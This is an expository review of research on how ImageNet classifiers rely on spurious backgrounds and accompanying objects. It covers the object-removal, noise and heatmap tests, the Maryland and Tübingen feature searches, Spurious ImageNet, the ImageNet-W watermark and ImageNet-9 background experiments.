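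The shape of the rectangle can still hint at what the object was. For example, the rectangle around a balance beam is likely to be long and thin. Filling the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the photograph makes it harder to detect, and this changed accuracy by less than a point for DeiT and two points for ResNet-50. The outline therefore explains only a small part of the result. However, filling also has a weakness, because it may add more of the spurious cue, such as extra leaves where the howler monkey was.

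#### The picture is unnatural

Ordinary training doesn't include photographs with grey holes, so a classifier may react to the hole itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the picture covered, the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. The predictions often changed even when the researchers covered the least important regions first.

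This bias would mostly lower the accuracies measured on Hard ImageNet. If grey patches push a network towards "crossword puzzle", a network that still predicts "dogsled" does so despite the patch, so the high accuracies may be underestimates. Low accuracies are harder to interpret. RIVAL10's objects are larger, so covering them hides more of the picture, and some of the near-zero accuracies there could be due to the patches rather than the loss of the object. The contrast between the two datasets therefore probably exaggerates how much more the networks depend on context in Hard ImageNet.

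The same bias complicates the comparison between DeiT and ResNet-50. DeiT may be more accurate after the object is removed because it copes better with covered regions. Its higher accuracy would also fit a greater sensitivity to spurious features, since Singla and colleagues tested 42 models and found transformers more sensitive to these features than convolutional networks.

#### Cleaner ways of removing an object

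Jain and colleagues propose a transformer-only method that deletes the object's patches from the input sequence instead of painting over them. With this method, a small vision transformer tended to keep its answer or switch to a related class.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested three multimodal language models on Hard ImageNet. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture, so the model could answer "no". They also compared pictures containing a strong accompanying cue with pictures in which an object detector found little or no sign of the cue. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models wrongly answered "yes".

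| Model | Object removed, strong cue | Object removed, weak or no cue | Black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 0.0 |

The low rates for black pictures show that the models don't simply tend to answer "yes". The difference between strong and weak cues is less certain. In their main experiments, Hosseini and colleagues tested many candidate cues per class and kept the one with the largest gap, which makes gaps look larger than they are. Deleting patches also leaves a hole in the shape of the object, because each remaining patch keeps its position information. The same models wrongly answered "yes" for only 9–18% of ordinary photographs that contained a strong cue but not the object. These photographs came from a different selection of ImageNet classes. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the higher rates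 after deletion to the models being unfamiliar with this kind of input.

Another option is to paint over the object to match its surroundings. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) did this to ImageNet's validation photographs in *Corner Cases*, using one program to trace each object within its labeled rectangle and another to paint over it. They then ranked the classes by how often ConvNeXt still named the missing object. Snorkel and volleyball, both in Hard ImageNet, were among the highest, along with bobsled, maypole, gondola, canoe and geyser. The overlap with Hard ImageNet is useful because Fatima and colleagues used a different network, a different way of removing the object and no labels of core or spurious features. However, their method could leave behind extra copies of an object that had no labeled rectangle.

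Nine of the ten classes that Fatima and colleagues list as depending most on the object itself are dog breeds. This makes sense, since you can't tell from a living room whether the missing dog was a Chihuahua or a Shih-Tzu. Accuracy after removal therefore depends both on how much the network relies on the surroundings and on how well they distinguish a class from the other possible answers.

Networks also name absent objects in unedited photographs that show only the spurious cue, such as Neuhaus and colleagues' example of bees on a feeder. These photographs avoid the unnatural appearance that editing can introduce.

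### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri and colleagues also compared the object and its surroundings directly, by adding random noise to one and then to the other. If noise on the background does more damage, the network is more sensitive to the background. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity, a measure that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues introduced with RIVAL10, is

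RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

RFS compares a network's accuracy with noise on the object to its accuracy with noise on the background. It divides the gap between the two by the largest gap possible for their average, so that networks with different overall resistance to noise can be compared. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. For example, if a network scores 80% with noise on the object and 60% with noise on the background, the average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and RFS is −20/60, or −0.33.

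On Hard ImageNet, the retrained DeiT scored −0.19 with moderate noise and −0.35 with strong noise, and the retrained ResNet-50 scored −0.18 and −0.27. The four additional networks, which kept their original 1,000 classes, scored between −0.53 and −0.01 with moderate noise. On the RIVAL10 photographs, the same four networks scored between 0.31 and 0.80.

These values need careful interpretation because a small gap in accuracy produces a large score when average accuracy is high. For example, accuracies of 95% and 88% give −0.41, although they differ by only seven points. Object size also affects the score. If the object fills a tenth of the picture, the background has nine times as many noisy pixels, so background noise could lower accuracy more even if the network made good use of the object.

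To check this, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same total amount of noise in both regions, so the noise was more concentrated on small objects. RFS was about the same on Hard ImageNet and RIVAL10 for the retrained networks at low noise levels, but it remained clearly lower on Hard ImageNet in the other settings. They conclude that models are arguably not learning to detect these objects at all. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because part of the effect depends on how the noise is distributed, and a network can be more sensitive to the background and still detect the object.

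### Heatmaps that miss the object

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that supported a prediction by weighting the features in a late layer by their influence on the class's logit. Moayeri and colleagues kept the regions above half the maximum possible value and calculated their intersection over union with the object's outline. This overlap was 20.9% for the retrained DeiT and 18.4% for ResNet-50. With their original last layers, DenseNet-161 scored 18% on Hard ImageNet and 44% on the RIVAL10 photographs, and VGG16 scored 17% and 30%. In examples with poor overlap, the heatmaps highlighted a gymnast, the dogs in front of a sled, a hockey stick and ice, the legs below a miniskirt, and the keys above a space bar.

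Small objects tend to get low intersection-over-union scores even when the heatmap is in the right place. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer divides the picture into a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so its heatmaps are coarse. If the highlighted region covers 20% of the picture and contains an object that covers 4%, the intersection over union is 20%, about the score the two retrained networks received.

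Positions in a late layer may also correspond poorly to positions in the picture. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested ImageNet-pretrained networks on pairs of pictures that differed only in a cue, either the background or an accompanying object. One layer at a time, they replaced the network's values at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the logit this removed. In 86–93% of the pairs, the replacement no longer had much effect from some layer onward, typically one 57–66% of the way through the network. By that point the cue's influence had spread beyond its original location.

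This experiment weakens the case for reading late-layer heatmaps literally, because a highlighted patch of snow could carry information that came from the sled, or the reverse. The ablations are safer in this respect because they remove the object before the network processes the image. The experiment doesn't show whether networks name absent objects, since the main object stayed in every picture and the pictures were composites from two artificial datasets.

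### Small objects and the standard crop

Objects in Hard ImageNet usually take up much less of the picture than those in RIVAL10 and are less often in the middle. Some are small, like a hockey puck. Others have an awkward shape, like a ski, or appear next to something much larger, like a snorkel on a swimmer. Fatima and colleagues used the labeled rectangles to measure object size and position for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the object's rectangle fills about half of the picture. "Balance beam" has the smallest objects and "volleyball" has the least central ones, and both classes are in Hard ImageNet.

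Size and position don't explain every case. Networks also rely on context for howler monkeys and baseball players, which are relatively large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this is because dense leaves and a baseball field are so easy to recognise. Across all classes, Fatima and colleagues found only a weak tendency for ConvNeXt to name a missing object more often when objects in its class are small and off-centre.

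The effect was much clearer when the researchers changed the objects' size themselves. They cut out each object's rectangle, resized it, and pasted it either onto its own background, with the original object painted over, or onto the background of another picture. When the object was in the centre and filled a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50 was right 72% of the time on the object's own background and 56% on a random one. When the object filled only a sixteenth, accuracy fell to 46% and 12%, so accuracy depended more on a matching background when the object was smaller. Moving the object to a corner of its own background mattered less, lowering accuracy by two points for the larger size and nine for the smaller.

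Standard ImageNet testing resizes each photograph and keeps only a central square, which can cut into off-centre objects. This crop never removes more than a quarter of an object in RIVAL10, but in Hard ImageNet it often removes much more, and sometimes the whole object. A network that still names the class correctly when the whole object is gone has relied entirely on the surroundings, even though the picture counts as intact in the test.

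## Which other ImageNet classes are recognised by what accompanies them?

The 15 classes in Hard ImageNet came from a University of Maryland group's search of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which found spurious features in 357. A group at the University of Tübingen later searched all 1,000 classes with a different method and found spurious features in 233. Each group found cases that the other missed.

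### The Maryland search: five features per class

Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes, and Singla and colleagues added the remaining 768. With five features per class, this gave 5,000 class-feature pairs.

Five workers judged each pair. They saw photographs with the responsible region highlighted, along with copies in which a program had changed the pixels to raise the feature's value, exaggerating whatever the feature detects. They also saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs. A pair counted as spurious if at least three workers decided that the feature detected the background or an object separate from the main one.

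Most workers judged the feature spurious in 630 of the 5,000 pairs, which covered 357 classes. In 15 of those classes, all five features were spurious. Some votes were close. For one feature of the class "Alpine ibex", two workers saw the animal, two the background and one a separate object, so the feature counted as spurious by three votes to two.

In a second study, workers checked whether each feature highlighted the same thing across a larger set of photographs from the class. They confirmed this for 96% of the core pairs but 87% of the spurious ones, so the spurious labels are somewhat less reliable.

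A feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, a feature that seems to respond to mountains is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski". In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 63.8% of the spurious features were core for some other class.

### The Tübingen search: splitting a logit into components

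The Maryland method can overlook a cue that appears in only a few photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feeder adds 6 to the "hummingbird" logit but appears in only 15% of the class's photographs. Its average contribution is 0.9, less than that of a feature that adds 1 to the logit in every photograph. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked at how contributions vary within a class instead of averaging them.

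The logit of class k is a sum of 2,048 terms, one per feature, plus the constant bₖ. Let ψₖ(x) be the list of these terms for photograph x, and ψ̄ₖ the average list over the class's training photographs. Principal component analysis finds directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the terms tend to rise and fall together. The contribution of component l to the logit is

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨ψₖ(x) − ψ̄ₖ, vₗ⟩

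Angle brackets mean that two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up, and 1 stands for a list of ones. The second bracket measures how far the photograph differs from the class average along vₗ. The first is the sum of the entries of vₗ, which converts that distance into a change in the logit. The full logit is then

fₖ(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + bₖ

The last two terms are the same for every photograph. The equation is exact because the directions are perpendicular and together cover every way a photograph can differ from the average.

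For example, suppose that a network has only three features, and that the terms they add to the "hummingbird" logit average 6 for the beak, 1 for red plastic and 1 for glass. In a photograph with a feeder, the terms are 6, 4 and 4. Plastic and glass appear together, so one component has the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71). Along this direction, the photograph is 3 × 0.71 + 3 × 0.71, or about 4.2, from the average. Multiplying this distance by the sum of the direction's entries, about 1.4, shows that the feeder has raised the logit by 6 compared with an average hummingbird photograph.

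The search then had four steps for each class:

1. Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that vary most across the class's training photographs. Like the Maryland group, they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50.
2. For each component, a program started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels, within a limit, to make αₗ as large as possible. With an ordinary network this would produce meaningless noise, but with an adversarially trained one it produces recognisable shapes.
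3. They kept the ten components whose generated images received the highest probability for the class. If an image with a feeder and no bird gets a high probability for "hummingbird", the feeder may be sufficient on its own.
4. A machine-learning researcher looked at each generated image, the five training photographs with the highest αₗ, and heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object.

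The labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

### Why the counts differ

The Maryland group counted any feature that workers judged to be outside the object, while the Tübingen group counted only harmful ones, which can trigger the class by themselves. The Tübingen group also required both labelers to agree, while the Maryland group required three votes out of five.

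Duplicate features raise the Maryland count further. For the class "groom", four of the five features responded to nearly the same photographs, yet workers judged three of them spurious and one core. Principal components overlap less because their directions are perpendicular.

The two groups also used different networks and examined different numbers of candidates. For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to the Maryland network and looked at only five components per class. With the looser Maryland criteria, they found more spurious features than the Maryland group had. The Tübingen total is therefore lower because its criteria were stricter.

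Neither total is a reliable count of the ImageNet classes that have spurious features, because both groups examined only a few candidates per class and relied on adversarially trained networks, which depend on backgrounds more than ordinary ResNets do. Of 100 classes that the Tübingen group selected for further testing, 46, including "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", had no spurious feature in the Maryland results.

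### The main cases

| Class | What accompanies the object | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | feeders, red flowers | Tübingen |
| Freight car | graffiti | Tübingen |
| Koala | eucalyptus and other plants | Tübingen |
| Fireboat | jets of water | both |
| Flagpole | US flags | Tübingen |
| Gondola | houses along a canal | Tübingen |
| Mountain bike | forest | Tübingen |
| Quill | handwriting | Tübingen |
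| Otter | rippling water | Maryland |
| Small white butterfly | purple flowers | Maryland |
| Bookcase | books | Maryland |

The evidence is strongest where researchers found real photographs of the cue without the object. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in Open Images, a public collection, by the value of a spurious component. They examined the top 625 that their network assigned to the class, and kept those in which the object was absent and three ordinary networks gave the same wrong answer. This left between 77 photographs (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car"). Many of the discarded photographs did show the object, so these counts are not error rates.

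The photographs found for "freight car" show graffiti on other things, and those found for "koala" show leaves. Neither graffiti nor eucalyptus is an ImageNet-1k class, so these photographs often have no correct label. One of the leaf photographs does contain a grasshopper, which is a class, but all four networks classified it as "koala". Many of the photographs found for "hummingbird" show red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and Open Images contains few of them, so the group added photographs of feeders from Flickr.

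The fireboat case, described earlier, is different because fountains also have jets of water and are a separate class. For "flagpole", the test photographs show flags with no pole. Flags and flagpoles appear together so often that a network has few examples from which to learn which one the label means.

The otter case has weaker support. Workers judged that the feature responds to rippling water, and when Moayeri and colleagues ranked the otter photographs by this feature, the lowest-ranked ones showed otters on snow or grass. Neither group reports testing water without an otter, so this cue may be spurious without being harmful.

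### Spurious ImageNet: photographs without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their cases into a test called Spurious ImageNet. For each case, the test has 75 photographs that contain the spurious feature but, according to two labelers, not the object. A classifier should assign the class a lower probability on these photographs than on validation photographs of the object.

The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. If every validation photograph is paired with every object-free photograph, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the validation photograph gets the higher probability. Perfect separation gives 1, and random ordering gives 0.5. For example, if two photographs of hummingbirds receive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two of empty feeders receive 0.7 and 0.2, the hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

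The table shows the average AUC over the 100 classes for some models trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5, a vision transformer | 87.1 | 0.882 |

ConvNeXt-L gives the object-free photograph the higher probability in about 20% of pairs. The rate is much higher for some classes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.279 for "flagpole", so in 72% of pairs it gave that class a higher probability for a photograph of a flag without a pole than for a validation photograph labeled "flagpole". Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a better score, as with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Most models trained on additional data score higher, but none reaches 1.

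A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. If it gives two photographs of hummingbirds "hummingbird" scores of 0.99 and 0.95, and two photographs of empty feeders 0.9 and 0.8, the AUC is 1, but it labels both feeders "hummingbird". A ConvNeXt-L with additional training data had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labeled most of the 75 photographs of handwriting "quill" (71% or 76%; the paper gives both figures). For "puck", its AUC was 0.69 and it labeled all 75 photographs "puck". The low AUC for "puck" may partly reflect poor validation photographs, in which the puck is often too small to see or cropped out.

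#### How the photographs were chosen

Spurious ImageNet includes a photograph only if at least two of four networks (the adversarially trained ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) had already misclassified it. Scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample, and the test doesn't measure how often networks label an ordinary photograph of a feeder "hummingbird".

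Choosing photographs because they fool ConvNeXt-B may also distort comparisons between models. It could partly explain why ConvNeXt-B (0.802) and ConvNeXt-L (0.803), a larger network of the same design, scored lower than ViT-B. But it can't explain all the differences, since ResNet-101 wasn't used to choose the photographs and scored even lower.

To check for this bias, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 photographs without using any network to choose them: ten each of feeders, canal buildings and US flags. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 labeled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The filtering therefore did not produce the effect, at least for this network and these three classes. They report no such check for the more accurate networks.

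### Photographs rich and poor in spurious cues

Moayeri and colleagues asked instead how accurate classifiers are on photographs that do contain the object but differ in how much of the spurious cue they show. They used the 357 classes from the Maryland search and gave each photograph a "spuriosity" score:

spuriosity(x) = (1/|S|) Σ (rⱼ(x) − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here S is the set of spurious features for the class, rⱼ(x) is the value of feature j for photograph x, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature within the class. The score is the average number of standard deviations by which the photograph's spurious features exceed their class means.

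They ranked the 50 validation photographs of each class by this score and compared accuracy on the top ten and bottom ten. All 89 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, were less accurate on the photographs with weak cues, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

The variance of the gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Classes with a large gap for one model also tended to have a large gap for another, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models. Two models therefore typically share about half of the variation between classes (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The appendix gives the 0.69 figure as r² in one passage, but the plotted values are ordinary correlations. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the design of the network.

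These two figures probably overstate the support for that conclusion, though it is plausible. The gap for a class depends on 20 photographs, whereas the gap for a model is an average over 7,140, so chance adds much more to the variation between classes. All the models were also tested on the same photographs. If the otters in the bottom ten photographs happen to be blurred or partly hidden, every model will show a large gap for "otter", whether or not it uses water as a cue.

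Another experiment avoids some of these problems by greying out, blurring or scrambling the region of each photograph that a feature responds to. The researchers measured the resulting change in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT. In one example, scrambling the books on a bookcase changed the prediction to "tobacco shop". Across the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, the two networks' changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72. Most of these features are core, though, so the correlation mainly shows that the two networks depend on similar regions, not specifically on the same spurious cues.

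#### When the cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the classes, models were *more* accurate when the spurious cue was weak. For "car wheel", accuracy was on average 54.2 points lower on photographs that prominently show a car's body. The body may be evidence for "car wheel", but it is stronger evidence for the classes of car.

Many of these errors are arguably correct answers that don't match the official label, such as a type of car for a picture of a whole car. For the five classes in which the cue lowered accuracy most, Moayeri and colleagues consulted the multiple labels that Beyer and colleagues had collected. Of the tenth of photographs with the strongest cues, 80% contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the tenth with the weakest cues.

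#### CLIP and adversarially trained models

Moayeri and colleagues compared types of model by fitting a line that predicts a model's accuracy on weak-cue photographs from its accuracy on strong-cue ones. Zero-shot CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet labels, were furthest above the line, and adversarially trained ResNets were furthest below it.

Singla and colleagues had earlier described zero-shot CLIP transformers as highly susceptible to spurious features. They added noise to parts of the photographs and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Moayeri and colleagues point out that models differ in how well they tolerate noise of any kind, so this measure is a poor basis for comparing CLIP with other models. Comparing models on unaltered photographs avoids this problem.

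### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have confirmed some of these cases and added others. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that distinguishes only freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier is a single layer trained on ImageNet photographs, using features from DINOv3, a large vision transformer.

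They started from a public list of 6,144 visual patterns found in CLIP's features and identified the few that best predict the classifier's answers. They strengthened or weakened each of these patterns in a photograph's representation and had an image generator draw the result. A change counted only if the classifier switched its answer on the new picture and the pattern had become stronger or weaker as intended.

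The pattern with the most such changes concerned the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came next, with 40 changes, followed by graffiti. The method thus recovered graffiti, the Tübingen group's freight-car cue, in a different kind of network. The tracks were a new finding. The classifier often labels a view down an empty track "freight car", but it has only two labels and must choose one. The edits also often redrew the whole scene instead of just adding rails. The effect on real photographs with tracks was small, with errors on one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Bender and colleagues also recovered the fireboat's water jet, but they had deliberately strengthened that association in the training data, so this only shows that the method works.

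In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Kang, Anzaku and colleagues tested all the classes on three vision transformers with the same design but different training. They deleted each photograph's 196 patches one at a time and measured a patch's influence as the fall in the correct class's probability. They then divided the largest influence outside the object's labeled rectangle by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the rectangle.

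Among correctly classified photographs, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average ratios for every model, between 2.6 and 5.0. "Volleyball", "balance beam" and "miniskirt" also appeared in the top ten for at least one model. Five of these six classes are also in Hard ImageNet, which is independent support because this method uses no labels of spurious features. Across all correctly classified photographs, the average ratio was 0.35 to 0.68, so the most influential patch usually lies on or near the object.

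The ratio has its own weaknesses. A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, and the largest of the 195 values outside it will tend to exceed the one value inside it, even if the model has no preference for the background. Some rectangles are also inconsistent. In one photograph of the class "rapeseed", the rectangle covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field. Deleting one patch at a time can also miss a cue that covers many patches, because the remaining patches still show it.

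Kang and colleagues also found photographs in which the most influential patches covered a watermark. One watermark was already known to affect a whole class.

### The watermark on the cartons

Many training photographs of the class "carton" have a line of Chinese text across the centre, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. These photographs probably come from sellers' web pages. None of the 50 validation photographs of cartons has this watermark, although the standard test usually contains the same cues as the training set.

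To measure the effect, researchers created ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated in transparent text over the centre of every picture. The table shows the results for models trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Accuracy with watermark (%) | Gain for cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 49.4 | 40 |
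| ViT-B | 75.9 | 67.2 | 34 |
| ViT-L | 79.6 | 73.4 | 34 |
| ViT-H, pretrained by filling in missing patches | 86.9 | 83.4 | 30 |

ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the cartons without the watermark and 88% with it. The watermark text means something different from the factory names, so the network responds to the presence of such text rather than its meaning. CLIP models show a similar but smaller effect.

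The fall in overall accuracy is harder to interpret. Across the whole set, ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, while its accuracy fell by 26.7 points. Many of the new errors were therefore probably answers other than "carton", perhaps because the text covers part of the object. The gain for cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, since covering a carton with text should otherwise make it harder to recognise.

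### Basketball players, dumbbells and huskies

Some of the best-known examples are older than these searches. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2018) reported that an ImageNet classifier associated "basketball" with people's skin colour. They showed pairs of similar photographs from the web, one with a Black player and one with a white player, that the classifier labelled differently. Such pairs suggest a bias but can't measure its size, because two real photographs also differ in clothing, posture and background. Kang and colleagues found that, for two of their three models, the most influential patch in basketball photographs often lies outside the ball. That would fit with the models relying on the players, but it doesn't show which of the players' characteristics matter.

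In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev and two colleagues at Google described a similar problem with dumbbells in their blog post *Inceptionism*. They started from random noise and adjusted the image until a network scored it highly as a dumbbell, much as the Tübingen group later did from plain grey. The resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached. This shows that arms raise the score, but not that an arm alone is enough for a network to label an image "dumbbell". "Dumbbell" is also one of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, so classifiers give that label to at least some photographs without a dumbbell.

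A third example is a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It is often cited as a case of a network learning something by accident. The classifier used features from a pretrained network, but it learned to link snow with wolves from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The researchers wanted to know whether people would notice the fault when shown which parts of a picture had determined the answer. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing these explanations and 25 did so afterwards. The experiment provides evidence about how people use explanations, but it did not test whether a network trained on the whole of ImageNet would confuse a husky in snow with a wolf.

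## How much can classifiers tell from the background alone?

The searches for spurious features looked for particular cues, such as graffiti or a bird feeder. The background as a whole can also indicate the class, even if no single part of it stands out. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much information about the class backgrounds contain and how much they mislead a classifier when they don't match the object.

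### ImageNet-9

The ImageNet-9 test sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs. Too few photographs came with a rectangle marking the object for the researchers to use narrower classes. A program traced the object's outline inside the rectangle, and the researchers removed the worst outlines from the test set by hand.

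Besides the originals, ImageNet-9 has seven altered versions of the photographs:

- Two versions remove the object's whole rectangle. One paints it black, and the other fills it with repeated strips of the background.
- One version paints only the object black, which leaves its silhouette.
- One version keeps the object and paints everything else black.
- *Mixed-Same* pastes the object onto a background from the same broad class.
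- *Mixed-Rand* pastes it onto a background from a random class.
- *Mixed-Next* pastes it onto a background from the next class in a fixed order, so the background always suggests the same wrong answer.

### Classifying pictures with no object

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three versions without an object. These networks classified 42–49% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, but this doesn't show that a normally trained network uses it. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs provides better evidence, since it scored 41% on the pictures with a filled-in rectangle despite never having trained on pictures without objects.

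Part of that score may come from the size of the removed rectangle, which roughly indicates the object's size. A network trained only on isolated objects, without backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the pictures with the rectangle removed. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 15%, so this effect is probably small.

A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored only 17.8% on the filled-in pictures. However, it chooses among 1,000 classes, and 370 of them belong to the nine groups. If answers outside those groups count as errors, random guessing would score about 4%, compared with 11% for a model that chooses among just the nine groups.

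Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested ImageNet classifiers on their usual 1,000 classes. They removed the objects from 1,137 validation photographs with a program that fills the gap with a plausible background, and a person checked every result. Six representative models predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of the wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the labels were shuffled. Some other wrong predictions matched what was left in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast. The study used only photographs from which the object could be removed cleanly, so the 13.3% may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

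### The background gap

To find out how much a background matters when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on two of the pasted versions:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The table shows the results, in percent, for two networks of the same design, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on all the ImageNet photographs in the nine broad classes.

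| Test pictures | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only, filled in | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |

For the ImageNet-trained network, the gap is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. The two networks in the table do about equally well with random backgrounds, but the nine-class network has a larger gap because it benefits more from a matching background.

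Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. They trained networks on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, because telling dog breeds apart might make a network rely more on the dog, but this reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Using 16 times as many training photographs hardly changed the gap.

#### Does pasting itself cause the errors?

A pasted object has rough edges and may carry traces of its old background, and either could confuse a classifier. The background gap therefore uses Mixed-Same as its baseline instead of the original photographs. This choice matters because the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell 13.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Same, more than twice its background gap.

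Not all of those 13.9 points are due to poor pasting. Mixed-Same matches only the broad class, so it may put a husky in a living room from a picture of a Chihuahua. Both pasted versions remove any benefit that a network gets from seeing huskies on snow, so the gap doesn't include that benefit and in this respect understates how much networks use backgrounds. But Mixed-Same may not fully control for pasting errors, because leftover traces of water around a fish stand out less against other water than against a road.

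Training on Mixed-Rand gives some evidence that the gap reflects what a network has learned about backgrounds. A network trained on these images, where the background is unrelated to the class, scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. But the training images also had rough edges, so the network may just have learned to ignore those edges.

A stricter control is to paste each object back onto its own background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with 800 objects from COCO, another collection of photographs, and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than eight. On one set of pictures, six of the 20 classifiers failed this check, so pasting alone can change the results even when the background stays the same.

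### What the 87.5% and 35% figures mean

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over many attempts. In a hypothetical example, if each of 207 backgrounds independently had a 1% chance of changing the answer, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁷, or 87.5%. With one random background per object, the nine-class ResNet-50 was still right about three quarters of the time.

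Some backgrounds mislead the network much more often than others. The most effective insect background made the same kind of network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. The figure for all the insect backgrounds together was 67%, so one picture accounted for most of the effect.

Xiao and colleagues also found that about 35% of the photographs "required" their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly.

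The drop in accuracy on Mixed-Rand probably overstates how much classifiers need the background, because these images usually have a wrong background rather than none, and pasting may also introduce errors. A network trained only on the smaller ImageNet-9 set was 86.0% accurate on the original images, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the total drop therefore occurred on Mixed-Same, where the background still matches the class. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 lost 20 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand, compared with 32 for the network trained on ImageNet-9.

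### Do more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to extract more information from backgrounds but are misled by them less. MobileNetV3, the least accurate of the five ImageNet-trained networks in their main comparison, scored 15.7% on the filled-in backgrounds and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate scored 20.6% and had a gap of 7.8 points. The trend is uneven, as EfficientNet-B0 had a smaller gap than MobileNetV3, at 11.9 points, but also scored lower on backgrounds, at 11.9%.

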